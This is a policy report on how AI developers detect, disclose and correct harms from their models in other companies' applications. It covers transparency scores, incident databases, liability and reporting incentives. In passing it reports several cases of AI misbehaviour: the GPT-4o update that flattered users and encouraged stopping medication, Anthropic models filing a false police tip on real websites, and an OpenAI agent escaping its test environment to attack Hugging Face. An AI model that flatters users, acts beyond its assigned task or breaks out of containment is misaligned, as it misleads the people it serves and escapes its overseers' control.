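*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first full account of what a developer can do once it knows enough to act. It focuses on catastrophes such as AI-designed pathogens and covers only models whose developers still control access, which excludes open-weight models. The table follows its categories but lists filters and rollback separately. The paper argues that such corrections can harm customers but doesn't measure how much, so the last column describes likely downsides.

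| Correction | Example | Cost to deployers that did nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User-level limits | Block people who misuse an application | Small if the developer can tell end users apart. Otherwise a whole application may lose access |
| Volume limits | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Busy applications slow down or turn customers away |
| Filters | Block any children's dose that doesn't mention the syrup's strength | Some correct answers disappear, and others arrive more slowly |
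| Capability restriction | Switch off web browsing, or retrain the model to refuse certain tasks | Features stop working, or deployers have to test their applications again |
| Use restriction | Forbid medical applications | Careful deployers in that field lose their product |
| Rollback | Return to the previous version | Improvements disappear, and prompts written for the newer version may work less well |
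| Withdrawal | Take the model off the market | The application stops until the deployer finds a replacement |

Even a mild correction can affect far more people than the fault did. In the example from the first section, a fault harmed 25 people in 5 million sessions. Suppose a filter would prevent 20 of those harms but wrongly block one answer in 1,000. With one answer per session, it would block about 5,000 good answers, or 250 for each harm prevented. The filter seems worthwhile if the chatbot tells those 5,000 people to ask a pharmacist instead, but it would not be if many of them needed an answer urgently and had nobody else to ask.

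Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as more businesses depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cause deaths. They recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also want contracts to permit these corrections and exempt them from uptime guarantees, so that developers aren't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. Refunds could compensate customers, but it's unclear what a developer would owe those customers' users.

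In the syrup case, the developer could first add a filter and then train the model to point out conflicts between documents. Retraining takes longer, and the developer has to check that it hasn't introduced new faults. Meanwhile, the pharmacy can delete the old leaflet the same afternoon.

### How other deployers hear about a fault

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers sort their customers in advance and first contact those with safety-critical products, such as mental health apps. For individual API subscribers, an email and a public announcement may be enough. Developers can do this only for customers whose products and contact details they know.

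During the 2025 faults, Anthropic posted notices on its public status page. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September, and in another update that day said it had found the causes and taken measures against each. Its 17 September notice linked to the full explanation. Anthropic began deploying its fix for the misdirected requests on 4 September and finished on its own services and Google's cloud by 16 September, but was still installing it on Amazon Bedrock when it published the explanation.

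A status page suits a temporary loss of quality, because deployers mostly need to know when it started and ended. A warning about dangerous advice also has to include the affected versions, an example of the error, a test that deployers can run and something they can do until the developer repairs the model. In the syrup case, the developer could tell deployers to look for duplicate documents and relax strict word limits. Deployers would have to decide whether to contact customers who had already received bad advice, because the developer can't contact those customers itself.

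### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

The best-known case of feedback leading a developer to withdraw a model update concerned OpenAI's own product. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, as Dai and colleagues recount. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

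- **24–25 April (Thursday and Friday).** OpenAI released the update.
- **26–27 April.** It monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended.
- **Late on 27 April.** It changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the problem quickly.
- **28 April.** It began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

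User feedback had also contributed to the problem. OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers', a decision it later called "the wrong call".

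OpenAI could act within days because it had written the system prompt, received the users' ratings, and knew exactly when it had changed the model. Users also knew whose product they were complaining about.

Suppose instead that the same model had flattered users of another company's wellness app. The ratings and complaints would have gone to that company, which might have blamed its own system prompt, especially if it had changed the prompt that week. OpenAI could not have rewritten the prompt for it. If OpenAI had still heard of the problem and returned to the previous version, an app set to use the latest version would have received the repair automatically, perhaps without its maker noticing either the faulty update or the rollback. An app locked to the faulty version would have kept flattering its users until its maker switched versions or OpenAI withdrew the faulty one.

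## What developers publish about misuse, incidents and feedback

OpenAI's account of the update that made ChatGPT flatter users gives dates, causes and the error of judgement behind the release. Developers seldom publish anything as thorough about applications that other companies built. Outsiders mostly have to infer what developers learn through private channels from transparency scores, reports on selected cases of misuse, counts of closed accounts and collections of news stories.

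### What a developer's silence can mean

If the developer of the model in the pharmacy's chatbot has published nothing about missing drug warnings, outsiders can't tell whether the model has never harmed anyone in this way, has harmed several people without the developer hearing of it, or has prompted many complaints that the developer hasn't disclosed.

How much silence shows depends on how good the developer's channels are and how willingly it publishes. Imagine that an outsider thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model seriously harmed someone through a customer's application last year. If it did, the developer had a one in five chance of finding out, and it publishes half of what it finds out. It would then stay silent 90 per cent of the time even when there had been a harm. After a year of silence, the outsider's estimate should fall only from 50 per cent to

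(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47 per cent.

If the developer instead had a 90 per cent chance of finding out and published everything, the same absence of reports would lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why it helps to know a company's reporting procedures, even in a year when it reports nothing.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

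*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the most systematic attempt to measure what developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from the sources of training data to the protection of whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. They settled disagreements by discussion, and each company could contest its scores.

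The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Much of that fall comes from changes to the index. Four of the 13 companies were new, and they scored between 14 and 32. The nine companies in both editions averaged 49, only about six points lower than the year before. The questions had also become harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine that stayed the same. But some companies did become more secretive. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. IBM's rose by 31 to 95, the highest in the index's history.

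Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM, which runs the project, 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 per cent in 2024 (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The researchers compiled reports for six others, including Anthropic, and these companies scored on average about half as much as those that submitted their own. Part of that gap exists because companies could supply information that outsiders could not find. Microsoft, which hosts models for many deployers, declined to take part and has no score.

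Five of the indicators bear directly on other companies' applications or on feedback. They ask a developer to disclose:

- the five leading outside products that use its model
- the five businesses that use the model most
- a procedure for misuse incidents, including how to report one, how fast the company responds and when it publishes the result
- a way for users to send feedback, with a summary of what they said
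- statistics on how often it enforces its usage policy

The clearest results are these:

| Disclosure | Companies that earned points | Companies that earned none |
|---|---|---|
| Outside products and business users (two points) | IBM and Writer, at least one each | Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek, OpenAI, xAI |
| Misuse procedure and feedback summary (two points) | IBM, both; Writer, at least one | Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, OpenAI, xAI |
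| Enforcement statistics (one point) | Anthropic | Meta, OpenAI |

Some of these results follow from the totals that Wan and colleagues give for groups of indicators. For example, Anthropic earned four of the seven points for monitoring after release. OpenAI earned five, and Anthropic earned the same points except the one for a bug bounty. Those make up Anthropic's four points, so it earned none for a misuse procedure or a feedback summary.

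A company can score zero and still have the information. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which contains OpenAI's answers and the reasons for its scores, OpenAI said that people can press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT or fill in a public form, but that it doesn't publish a summary of this feedback. It therefore scored zero on feedback. It disclosed nothing about outside products, business users or misuse incidents.

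A point also doesn't always mean that a company knows much, because a developer can earn the points for outside products and business users by stating that it doesn't have the figures. The researchers introduced this rule because other companies hold some of the facts, and they wanted to find out where the gaps are. IBM and Writer, two of the most open companies in the index, say that they lack information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what. Both companies sell mainly to businesses, and if they don't know what happens in their customers' applications, more secretive developers may not know either.

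Scores can also fall when a company's practice hasn't changed. In 2024, OpenAI earned a point for explaining that it enforced its usage policy with classifiers, human reviewers and investigations of unusual API traffic. In 2025, it mentioned only that its o3 model could refuse to use an image tool, and lost the point. But its documentation shows that it was still monitoring its API for abuse.

As a group, the companies disclosed much more about their usage policies than about how their models were used or what effects they had. They earned 69 per cent of the available points for usage policies, 43 per cent for monitoring after release, 29 per cent for impact and 25 per cent for usage data. Every company explained which uses it forbids, but none gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

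The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. It assessed the models that companies considered their most important in May 2025, so it can't show whether the companies have become more open since the EU began enforcing its rules for model developers in August 2026. Wan and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from these companies. Since incident reports also go to the authorities, there is little reason to expect the rules alone to change the five scores.

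### Partnership on AI's review

A second assessment, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, was published in spring 2026 and looked only at what happens after release. Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports on 13 organisations. Nine of the organisations were also in the index, and the other four were Microsoft, Cohere, Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI (Smith, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026).

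The review covers the four practices that the same two authors had set out a year earlier. They split these into 19 smaller activities, such as publishing summaries of incident reports, and judged how far the leading organisations and the rest of the field had progressed in each practice. For the two that matter most here, the ratings were:

| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
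|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings describe the change between 2025 and 2026, from a low starting point. In their 2025 report, Tanjaya and Pratt found little evidence that organisations shared even summaries of their monitoring results. Most developers gave users some way to send feedback, but they didn't usually summarise it and said little about how they handled complaints. Even after "moderate" progress, developers could still be publishing very little.

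The review concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it may affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Developers report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other kinds of misuse is unknown. They voluntarily report some security incidents but often overlook broader harms to users. Partnership on AI also found that developers put more effort into collecting feedback on security risks than on other safety problems, which fits the narrow scope of their bug bounties.

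Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft helped to found Partnership on AI, so it isn't a neutral outsider, though this would matter more if its ratings had been favourable. Its judgements are also broader than the index's yes-or-no scores and harder for a reader to check. But the two groups found the same gap using different methods, and both assessments cover companies that publish a good deal on other subjects.

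The gap may be hard to close for reasons Tanjaya and Pratt gave in 2025. A model developer may have no access to an application's data, and the company that runs the application may be unable to share it because of privacy rules or worries about competitors. Without agreed responsibilities, each can say the other is responsible. Even if a developer published every report it holds, readers could learn almost nothing about the pharmacy's chatbot.

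The same report recommends that both kinds of company publish aggregates of the information they already have. For the pharmacy chain, this might mean a yearly count of complaints about medical advice, with no names or transcripts. A developer could add up these counts from many customers if they all counted the same things. There is currently no standard template, so companies might record the same event differently, for example as an "incident" or as "user feedback".

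### Threat reports

Developers' most detailed publications on misuse are threat reports, in which a company describes people it caught using its models for fraud, hacking or propaganda. An Anthropic transparency document lists three from 2025: general reports from March and August, and one about an espionage campaign. OpenAI has published similar reports since 2024.

Threat reports give details that the scorecards lack, such as what the culprits asked for and how the company responded. These can help other developers recognise the same methods. But the company chooses which cases to publish, and it has a strong incentive to choose ones in which it caught somebody. The reports can show that a kind of misuse happens, but not how often.

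A company can publish misuse reports without having a public procedure for incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) noted Anthropic's regular misuse reports but found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents. The indicator is part of a safety scorecard by the institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Its finding agrees with Anthropic's zero in the Transparency Index. A report about hackers wouldn't tell the daughter in the pharmacy case where to send a complaint, how soon to expect an answer or whether anyone else would read about it.

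The table compares three cases of misuse with two from earlier sections that involved no criminals. Knowing who noticed each case and whose product was involved helps show which channels work.

| Case | Who noticed it | Where the model was at work |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts producing spam for search engines | Anthropic, using Clio | Anthropic's own free service |
| Iranian influence operation, 2024 | OpenAI, helped by findings that Microsoft had published | ChatGPT |
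| Espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool |
| FoloToy's teddy bear, 2025 | PIRG, a consumer group | Another company's toy |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, 2026 | Anthropic, after about two months | Anthropic's own testing |

Four of the five cases involved the developer's own product or test, and the developer found the problem itself, once with another company's help. The bear was the only product that another business had built, and in the public account, outsiders were the first to raise the problem. No deployer reported its own application in any of these cases.

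Five cases chosen for their variety can't establish a general rule, and there are counterexamples. In one, described in its August 2025 report, Anthropic identified harm in an application that somebody else had built. The application was a bot on the messaging service Telegram that helped scammers write romantic messages to their victims and advertised Claude as one of its models. But the bot existed to help people commit fraud, so its purpose was easier to see than a fault in an honest company's product would be. Its operator was also very unlikely to report it.

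The subject of these reports, people who set out to do wrong, matters as much as the selection of cases. Neither the ibuprofen answer nor the sealed grille that poisoned a couple would belong in one, because nobody in those cases misused anything. A developer could know about both and publish a threat report every month without mentioning either.

### Counts of closed accounts and child-abuse reports

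Statistics avoid the problem of hand-picked cases but can be hard to interpret. Some companies count the accounts they close for breaking their rules. If that number doubles, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have gained users, improved its classifiers or tightened its policy.

Counts of closed accounts are hard to interpret for business customers, because one closed API account may have belonged to a toymaker with thousands of customers or a student who never launched anything. A total that also includes individual users' accounts reveals very little about deployers. A developer's figures would be more informative if it counted API accounts separately and gave the reason for each closure, along with whether its own monitoring or someone else's report led to it. If nearly every closure began with the company's classifiers, that would suggest that the other channels provide little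 information, or that the company seldom acts on it.

Developers publish the number of reports they make of child sexual abuse material more regularly than any other statistic, largely because US law requires online services to report apparent cases they become aware of to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. By its own count, OpenAI made fewer than 1,000 such reports in the first half of 2024 and about 75,000 in the first half of 2025. Abuse almost certainly didn't grow that much. OpenAI said it had gained users, added more ways to upload images and expanded its capacity to review reports, so the increase is partly a sign of better reporting.

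Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report is risky. A developer that reports 50 incidents may have a more dangerous model than one that reports five, or it may be searching more thoroughly. Readers could begin to tell the difference if companies also published how many requests they checked and which methods they used. No national centre collects reports of wrong medical or household advice, there is no general legal duty to report it, and developers publish no comparable series of figures for it.

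Developers publish some reports to comply with other laws. According to its transparency document, Anthropic publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and other intermediary services. Such reports generally cover content moderation, including orders from authorities, notices from users and the company's decisions. They could include a complaint about illegal content in a chatbot, but an answer that dangerously omits a drug warning is not illegal content.

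### Anthropic's own models on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. The incomplete visa applications and the false police tip described earlier come from this disclosure. In both cases, Anthropic had chosen the tasks and was running the models itself, and no customer's product was involved.

Even so, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, and up to five months passed between the first visa application and the company's report to the government. No one at Anthropic was looking at the right part of the record at the time. A researcher testing whether a model can complete a form will naturally check the result, and may not ask whether the form was real. The usual obstacles don't explain the delays, because Anthropic had no reseller between itself and the model, no customer's trade secrets to respect, and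 no need to find out which company had built the application.

The episode weakens the assumption that a developer with full access to the text will soon know what its model has done. In the pharmacy case, a developer that hosted the model would have had the leaflet, the question and the answer on its machines, and might never have looked at them. But developers are not necessarily even slower to notice harm in customers' applications. A customer's traffic may pass through classifiers that a company doesn't apply to its own tests. A deployer's users can also complain, whereas the officials affected in the testing cases had no obvious reason to connect an odd form or a useless tip with an AI company.

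Publishing incidents doesn't show that a developer was unusually careless. Anthropic has several embarrassing incidents on its public record because it found these cases and published them. If another developer's models did the same things and nobody checked, those incidents would not be public.

### Public incident databases

Databases run by outsiders don't depend on a developer's willingness to publish. The AI Incident Database, which Partnership on AI helped start, collects reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from the news, and groups articles about the same event into one entry. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor that gathers news stories automatically.

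A 55 per cent increase in a year could reflect more harm, more people using AI, more journalists covering it or more volunteers submitting articles. The total is tiny compared with the number of people who use these systems, so it can't be close to a full count. In the example from the first section, a fault in one model injured 25 people across 100 applications. If newspapers covered one in every hundred such injuries, the database would contain an average of 0.25 entries about the fault, and there would be a 78 per cent chance that it contained none.

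A database can bring together cases that nobody else has compared. An entry in the AI Incident Database can name a system's alleged developer separately from its alleged deployer, so an entry on FoloToy's bear can record both OpenAI and the toymaker. A reader could search for one developer's name and find faults in a toy, a shopping assistant and a medical app built by three different companies. The developer could run the same search for free, without asking its customers.

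This works only if the entry names the right model, and there seem to be no published figures on how often entries do. Entries can hardly be more precise than the articles they are based on, and a journalist writing about a chatbot's bad advice may know only the name on the website. Some companies don't disclose the model behind their product, or make claims about it that the developer disputes. Even a correct name may not identify the version that produced the answer.

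The databases also reflect what the press considers newsworthy. Newspapers will cover a teddy bear that talks about sex, but probably not an elderly man with a stomach bleed. Tanjaya and Pratt noted in 2025 that there is little infrastructure for coordinated reporting around these databases. Adding an entry doesn't by itself notify the model's developer, so unless someone there searches the database, a report can be public for months without reaching the engineers who could act on it.

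## Who gains and who loses when harms are reported upstream

A deployer could report a harm to the model developer the same day it learns of it. Contracts and the law mostly leave that choice to the deployer, so its decision depends a lot on what it expects to gain or lose. Some people argue that, because of these incentives, voluntary reports will never give developers enough information. Whether developers *should* have more information about other companies' products is a separate question.

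### The case that voluntary reporting will fall short

The argument has three premises:

1. Knowing about a harm can create legal duties, and a written report proves that somebody knew.
2. A deployer that reports a harm risks suspension, lost customers and exposure to a supplier that may also be a competitor.
3. Most of the benefit of a report goes to other businesses and their customers.

If all three are true, deployers will report fewer harms than would be best for everyone, even if most of them mean well.

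### How knowledge creates legal duties

In US negligence law, a company is careless if it fails to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that a filter for dangerous home improvement advice would cost a model developer $50,000, and that a poisoning would cause a loss of $2 million. If the developer has good reason to put the chance of a poisoning at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $2,000 and it can reasonably do without the filter. After three reports of sealed gas grilles, it might have to put the chance at 1 in 10. The expected loss is then $200,000, and doing without the filter looks negligent. Courts rarely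 do this arithmetic explicitly, but reports of earlier accidents affect their judgement in much the same way.

Knowledge can also create a duty to warn. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of US law, a seller must warn customers after a sale if it knew or should have known of a substantial risk, and the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. The seller must also be able to identify people who are probably unaware of the risk and give them a warning they can use. A developer that had heard about the grilles and had its customers' email addresses would meet most of these conditions, though not every state recognises this duty and courts haven't settled when an AI model counts as a product.

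The duty also covers what a seller *should have known*, so a developer that threw away complaints unread could end up worse off than one that read them. That is a good reason not to ignore complaints that have already arrived, but a weaker reason to ask for more. A dated email easily proves what a company knew. Proving what it should have known is harder, because an injured person's lawyers have to show what a careful developer would have looked for, and there is no settled standard for monitoring other companies' applications.

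A ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how knowing about a defect can expose a supplier to legal claims. A mother sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, where the app's founders had developed the underlying technology. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed, including a claim against Google as the maker of a component. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided the wrongdoing, because the complaint plausibly alleged that Google actually knew the product was defective. At that stage a court assumes the alleged facts are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what Google knew.

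A company's own monitoring can also become evidence against it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm content without ending the conversations. A developer that didn't scan messages for self-harm content would have no such flags for plaintiffs to cite, but they could fault it for not scanning.

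In both cases the knowledge mattered most for the company upstream or the one doing the monitoring. A deployer is in a different position because it already has the customer's complaint on file, where opposing lawyers can demand it. Forwarding the complaint adds little to the evidence of what the deployer knew, and may help it argue that it acted responsibly. The new legal risk falls mainly on the developer that receives the report, which may be one reason the standard contracts examined earlier don't call for such reports.

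Ignorance will protect companies less in the EU, where a new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed, but not merely by showing that the company didn't know about it. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. If a company refuses to disclose evidence after a court orders it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

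US law may move in the same direction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that act on their own. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Several senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent harm, and it probably would. But it would also make each record of a harm a greater legal risk to whoever holds it, unless the law penalised failing to look for harms at least as heavily as finding them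 and not acting.

### Suspension, lost customers and competition

FoloToy lost access to OpenAI's models the day after a consumer group published what its teddy bear had said. Another toymaker that found a similar fault in its own product might decide not to tell OpenAI, for fear of losing access too.

Staying quiet about a fault would often be a mistake for a toymaker. It needs a product that works, and it can't retrain the model. If a journalist finds the fault first, the toymaker may lose both its reputation and its supplier. The model developer also has a commercial reason to keep an honest, paying customer. FoloToy didn't report itself, so its suspension doesn't show how OpenAI treats companies that do.

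Still, a deployer can rely only on the developer's goodwill. Neither standard contract bars the developer from suspending a customer because of something it reported. Anthropic can also end a contract without giving a reason, so the deployer might never learn whether its report contributed to the decision.

A good report includes the system prompt, the documents the software retrieved and the task at which the product failed, all of which would be useful to a rival's engineers. The risk of sharing these details depends on whether the model developer is a competitor. A pharmacy chain has little to fear from a developer that doesn't sell medicines, but a company that makes a coding assistant may be buying its model from a firm that has its own coding assistant.

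Model developers have the same worry about each other. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body that includes the largest developers, warns that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if companies fear penalties, competitive disadvantage or lawsuits. The forum needed a formal agreement with intellectual property protections and antitrust safeguards before six of its members began to exchange information. Small deployers have no such agreement when they report harms by emailing a developer's safety mailbox.

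### Most of the benefit goes to others

Suppose a fault in a model will cause $500,000 of harm, split equally among the customers of 100 deployers, unless somebody reports it. A deployer that discovers the fault would save only $5,000 from a repair, even if it would otherwise have to pay for all the harm to its own customers.

Reporting also costs something. Say that the deployer expects to spend $3,000 on staff and lawyers. It sees a 2 per cent chance of a suspension that would cost it $400,000, and a 1 per cent chance that its report will lose it a $1 million lawsuit. Its expected cost is

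$3,000 + 0.02 × $400,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $21,000.

A report worth $500,000 to everyone together would therefore leave this deployer $16,000 worse off. (The figures are invented, and a deployer whose lawyers pointed out that the complaint was already in its files would expect a smaller legal cost.)

A deployer with a tenth of the traffic would save $50,000 and, if its costs were the same, would report without encouragement. Large deployers also have account managers to call and enough cases to convince an engineer. Small businesses are therefore the least likely to report without encouragement, and their scattered cases are the ones a developer most needs to pool.

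Insurance could narrow the gap. Liability policies commonly require a business to tell its insurer promptly about an accident that may lead to a claim. An insurer that covered hundreds of deployers would see the same fault in several of them and pay for the resulting injuries, so it would have good reason to contact the model developer. But insurers can also decline to cover these harms. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A deployer whose policy contains such an exclusion has less reason to report AI-related accidents to its insurer.

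### What deployers do in practice

There seem to be no published figures on how often deployers report harms to model developers. The closest evidence is *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025), a study of software engineers who build products on models trained by others. The researchers interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each, used the answers to design a survey that 86 people completed, and then compared the engineers' concerns with 874 cases from the AI Incident Database.

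The engineers were generally well aware of safety problems, including faulty model behaviour, data leaks and misuse, but their responses varied widely and were not systematic. Some monitored their products regularly or added technical safeguards, and some relied on outside parties. They often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and choosing a model, which is when a team could ask a supplier how to report a fault. They complained of poor documentation, a lack of concrete guidance and inadequate methods for monitoring a product after launch.

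Gao and colleagues recruited most of their interviewees through Hugging Face, a site for sharing downloadable models, so the results may not apply to businesses that rent a model through an API. The interviews covered concerns, practices and difficulties in general, not reporting to the model's developer specifically. The incident database records what went wrong but not whom the deployer told, so it can't fill that gap.

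The results also suggest that deployers may stay silent because they don't monitor their products and so have nothing to report, whatever their incentives. If the pharmacy never links the bleed to the chatbot, protection from lawsuits won't lead it to file a report. A simple form and clear instructions might prompt more reports from some deployers than a change in the law would.

Experience with medical devices supports the argument more directly. In 1986 the US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that hospitals reported less than 1 per cent of their problems with devices. The more serious the problem, the less likely the regulator was to hear of it. Hospitals had no duty to report until Congress imposed one in 1990.

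AI developers have been slow to disclose their own failures. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story, OpenAI and other firms later disclosed a series of similar breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and in some cases after independent researchers had found them. These companies employ whole safety teams, so small deployers with less expertise and less public scrutiny are unlikely to be more forthcoming.

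### The case that developers should know more

The argument for telling developers more is that they can combine evidence from many applications, which no single deployer can do, and they can change the model. If the harm this prevents outweighs the drawbacks of reporting, developers should learn more than they do now.

BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, disputes that developers are well placed to see across applications. The US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had proposed that developers monitor misuse of their models and ask distributors to report what they find. BSA replied that this was impractical in many cases because a developer often can't see how people use its model or who its customers' customers are.

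BSA adds that a software company that builds the model into a product for other businesses may also see very little, because its contracts and privacy policies often prevent it from looking at its customers' data. If a bank buys a customer service tool from such a company, only the bank knows what the tool told a customer and what happened next. BSA would therefore give the main role in detecting and reporting misuse to the business that uses the finished product, though it acknowledges that this business may miss things too.

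BSA's members include OpenAI, Microsoft and many companies that build on other firms' models, and a duty to monitor would cost most of them money. BSA's description is still accurate, as the earlier comparison of hosting arrangements shows. It is an argument against a duty to monitor other companies' applications, but a much weaker one against a duty to accept reports about them. If the bank knows most, it could report what it knows. In BSA's own template for sharing information along the supply chain, nearly all the information goes downstream, from the developer towards the user. The main exception is contact information for reporting problems with the model, which BSA recommends that developers include in their documentation.

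Another objection is that the deployer, who knows the context, should be responsible for the result. The pharmacy chose the word limit and could quickly remove it. If everyone expects the model developer to look after safety, the pharmacy may test its chatbot less carefully.

For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, academia and open-source projects. The engineers often thought that questions about harm were outside their power, skills or responsibility. Because they built systems from ready-made modules, they could regard such questions as the job of whoever came before or after them in the chain.

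Widder and Nafus criticise ethics guidelines that assume an engineer can see and control everything. They don't call for somebody to oversee the whole chain, and would prefer people to take responsibility within the working relationships they actually have. A named person at the developer whom the pharmacy can call would fit this idea better than a classifier that scans the pharmacy's traffic. The pharmacy would still be responsible for its chatbot, since reporting a fault doesn't excuse a business from fixing its own part.

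*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), by Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company doesn't know who else is in the chain or what they do. Cobbe, Veale and Singh see this as an obstacle to holding anyone to account, because responsibility for one outcome is spread over companies that may not know of each other.

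Reporting harms upstream could also give more power to the few large companies that supply the models and cloud services many others depend on, and whose standard terms largely determine who bears which risks. This complicates the argument that developers should know more. A company that received detailed reports from every pharmacy, bank and law firm would learn which products were succeeding, what customers wanted and where its own next application might sell. It could also use safety as a reason to cut off a business it disliked. Some customers will resist even modest questions, as the Pentagon did when it objected to Anthropic seeking "an approval role".

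Privacy adds to the cost, since a transcript can identify a patient even without his name.

How serious these objections are depends mostly on how the developer gets its information. Reading all the traffic in the example from the first section would mean processing 5 million sessions to find 25 injuries. If deployers instead sent a redacted account of each injury, the developer would receive at most 25 transcripts. It would learn little about its customers' businesses, and could keep the reports away from its sales and product teams. So there is a good case for telling developers more about harms, but a much weaker one for telling them more about everything else, particularly as Anthropic took two months to notice a false police tip in traffic it could read in full.

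### What other industries do

US medical device rules are an example of a legal duty to inform the manufacturer about harm. A hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer within ten working days. If the patient was seriously injured but survived, the hospital must tell the manufacturer, or the FDA if it doesn't know who made the device. The manufacturer then has its own duty to report to the FDA.

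The comparison fails because a model developer is more like the supplier of a part than the maker of the device. If an infusion pump fails because of a faulty sensor, the hospital has a duty to contact the pump's maker but not the sensor's supplier. The maker would normally trace the fault to the sensor and complain to the supplier itself. Under the same rule, a report about the pharmacy chatbot would go to the pharmacy. The chatbot's users also have no label to consult like the one on the pump that names its maker.

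People who report unsafe events in aviation have some protection. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send their reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

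A promise not to take away a pilot's licence gives the pilot a reason to report. The deployer of a shopping assistant usually has no licence to lose, and mainly fears its supplier, its customers and their lawyers. NASA's system does not protect pilots from passengers' lawsuits. It also excludes accidents, whereas a model developer would most want to hear about cases in which somebody was hurt. A pilot sees the incident first-hand, while a deployer may know only that a customer is angry.

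Software companies have a settled routine for handling security flaws, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher reports a flaw privately to the company that can repair it, gives it a fixed period to do so, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Researchers also gained some legal protection in 2022, when the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes a voluntary framework meant to give similar clarity to people who study unexpected AI behaviour.

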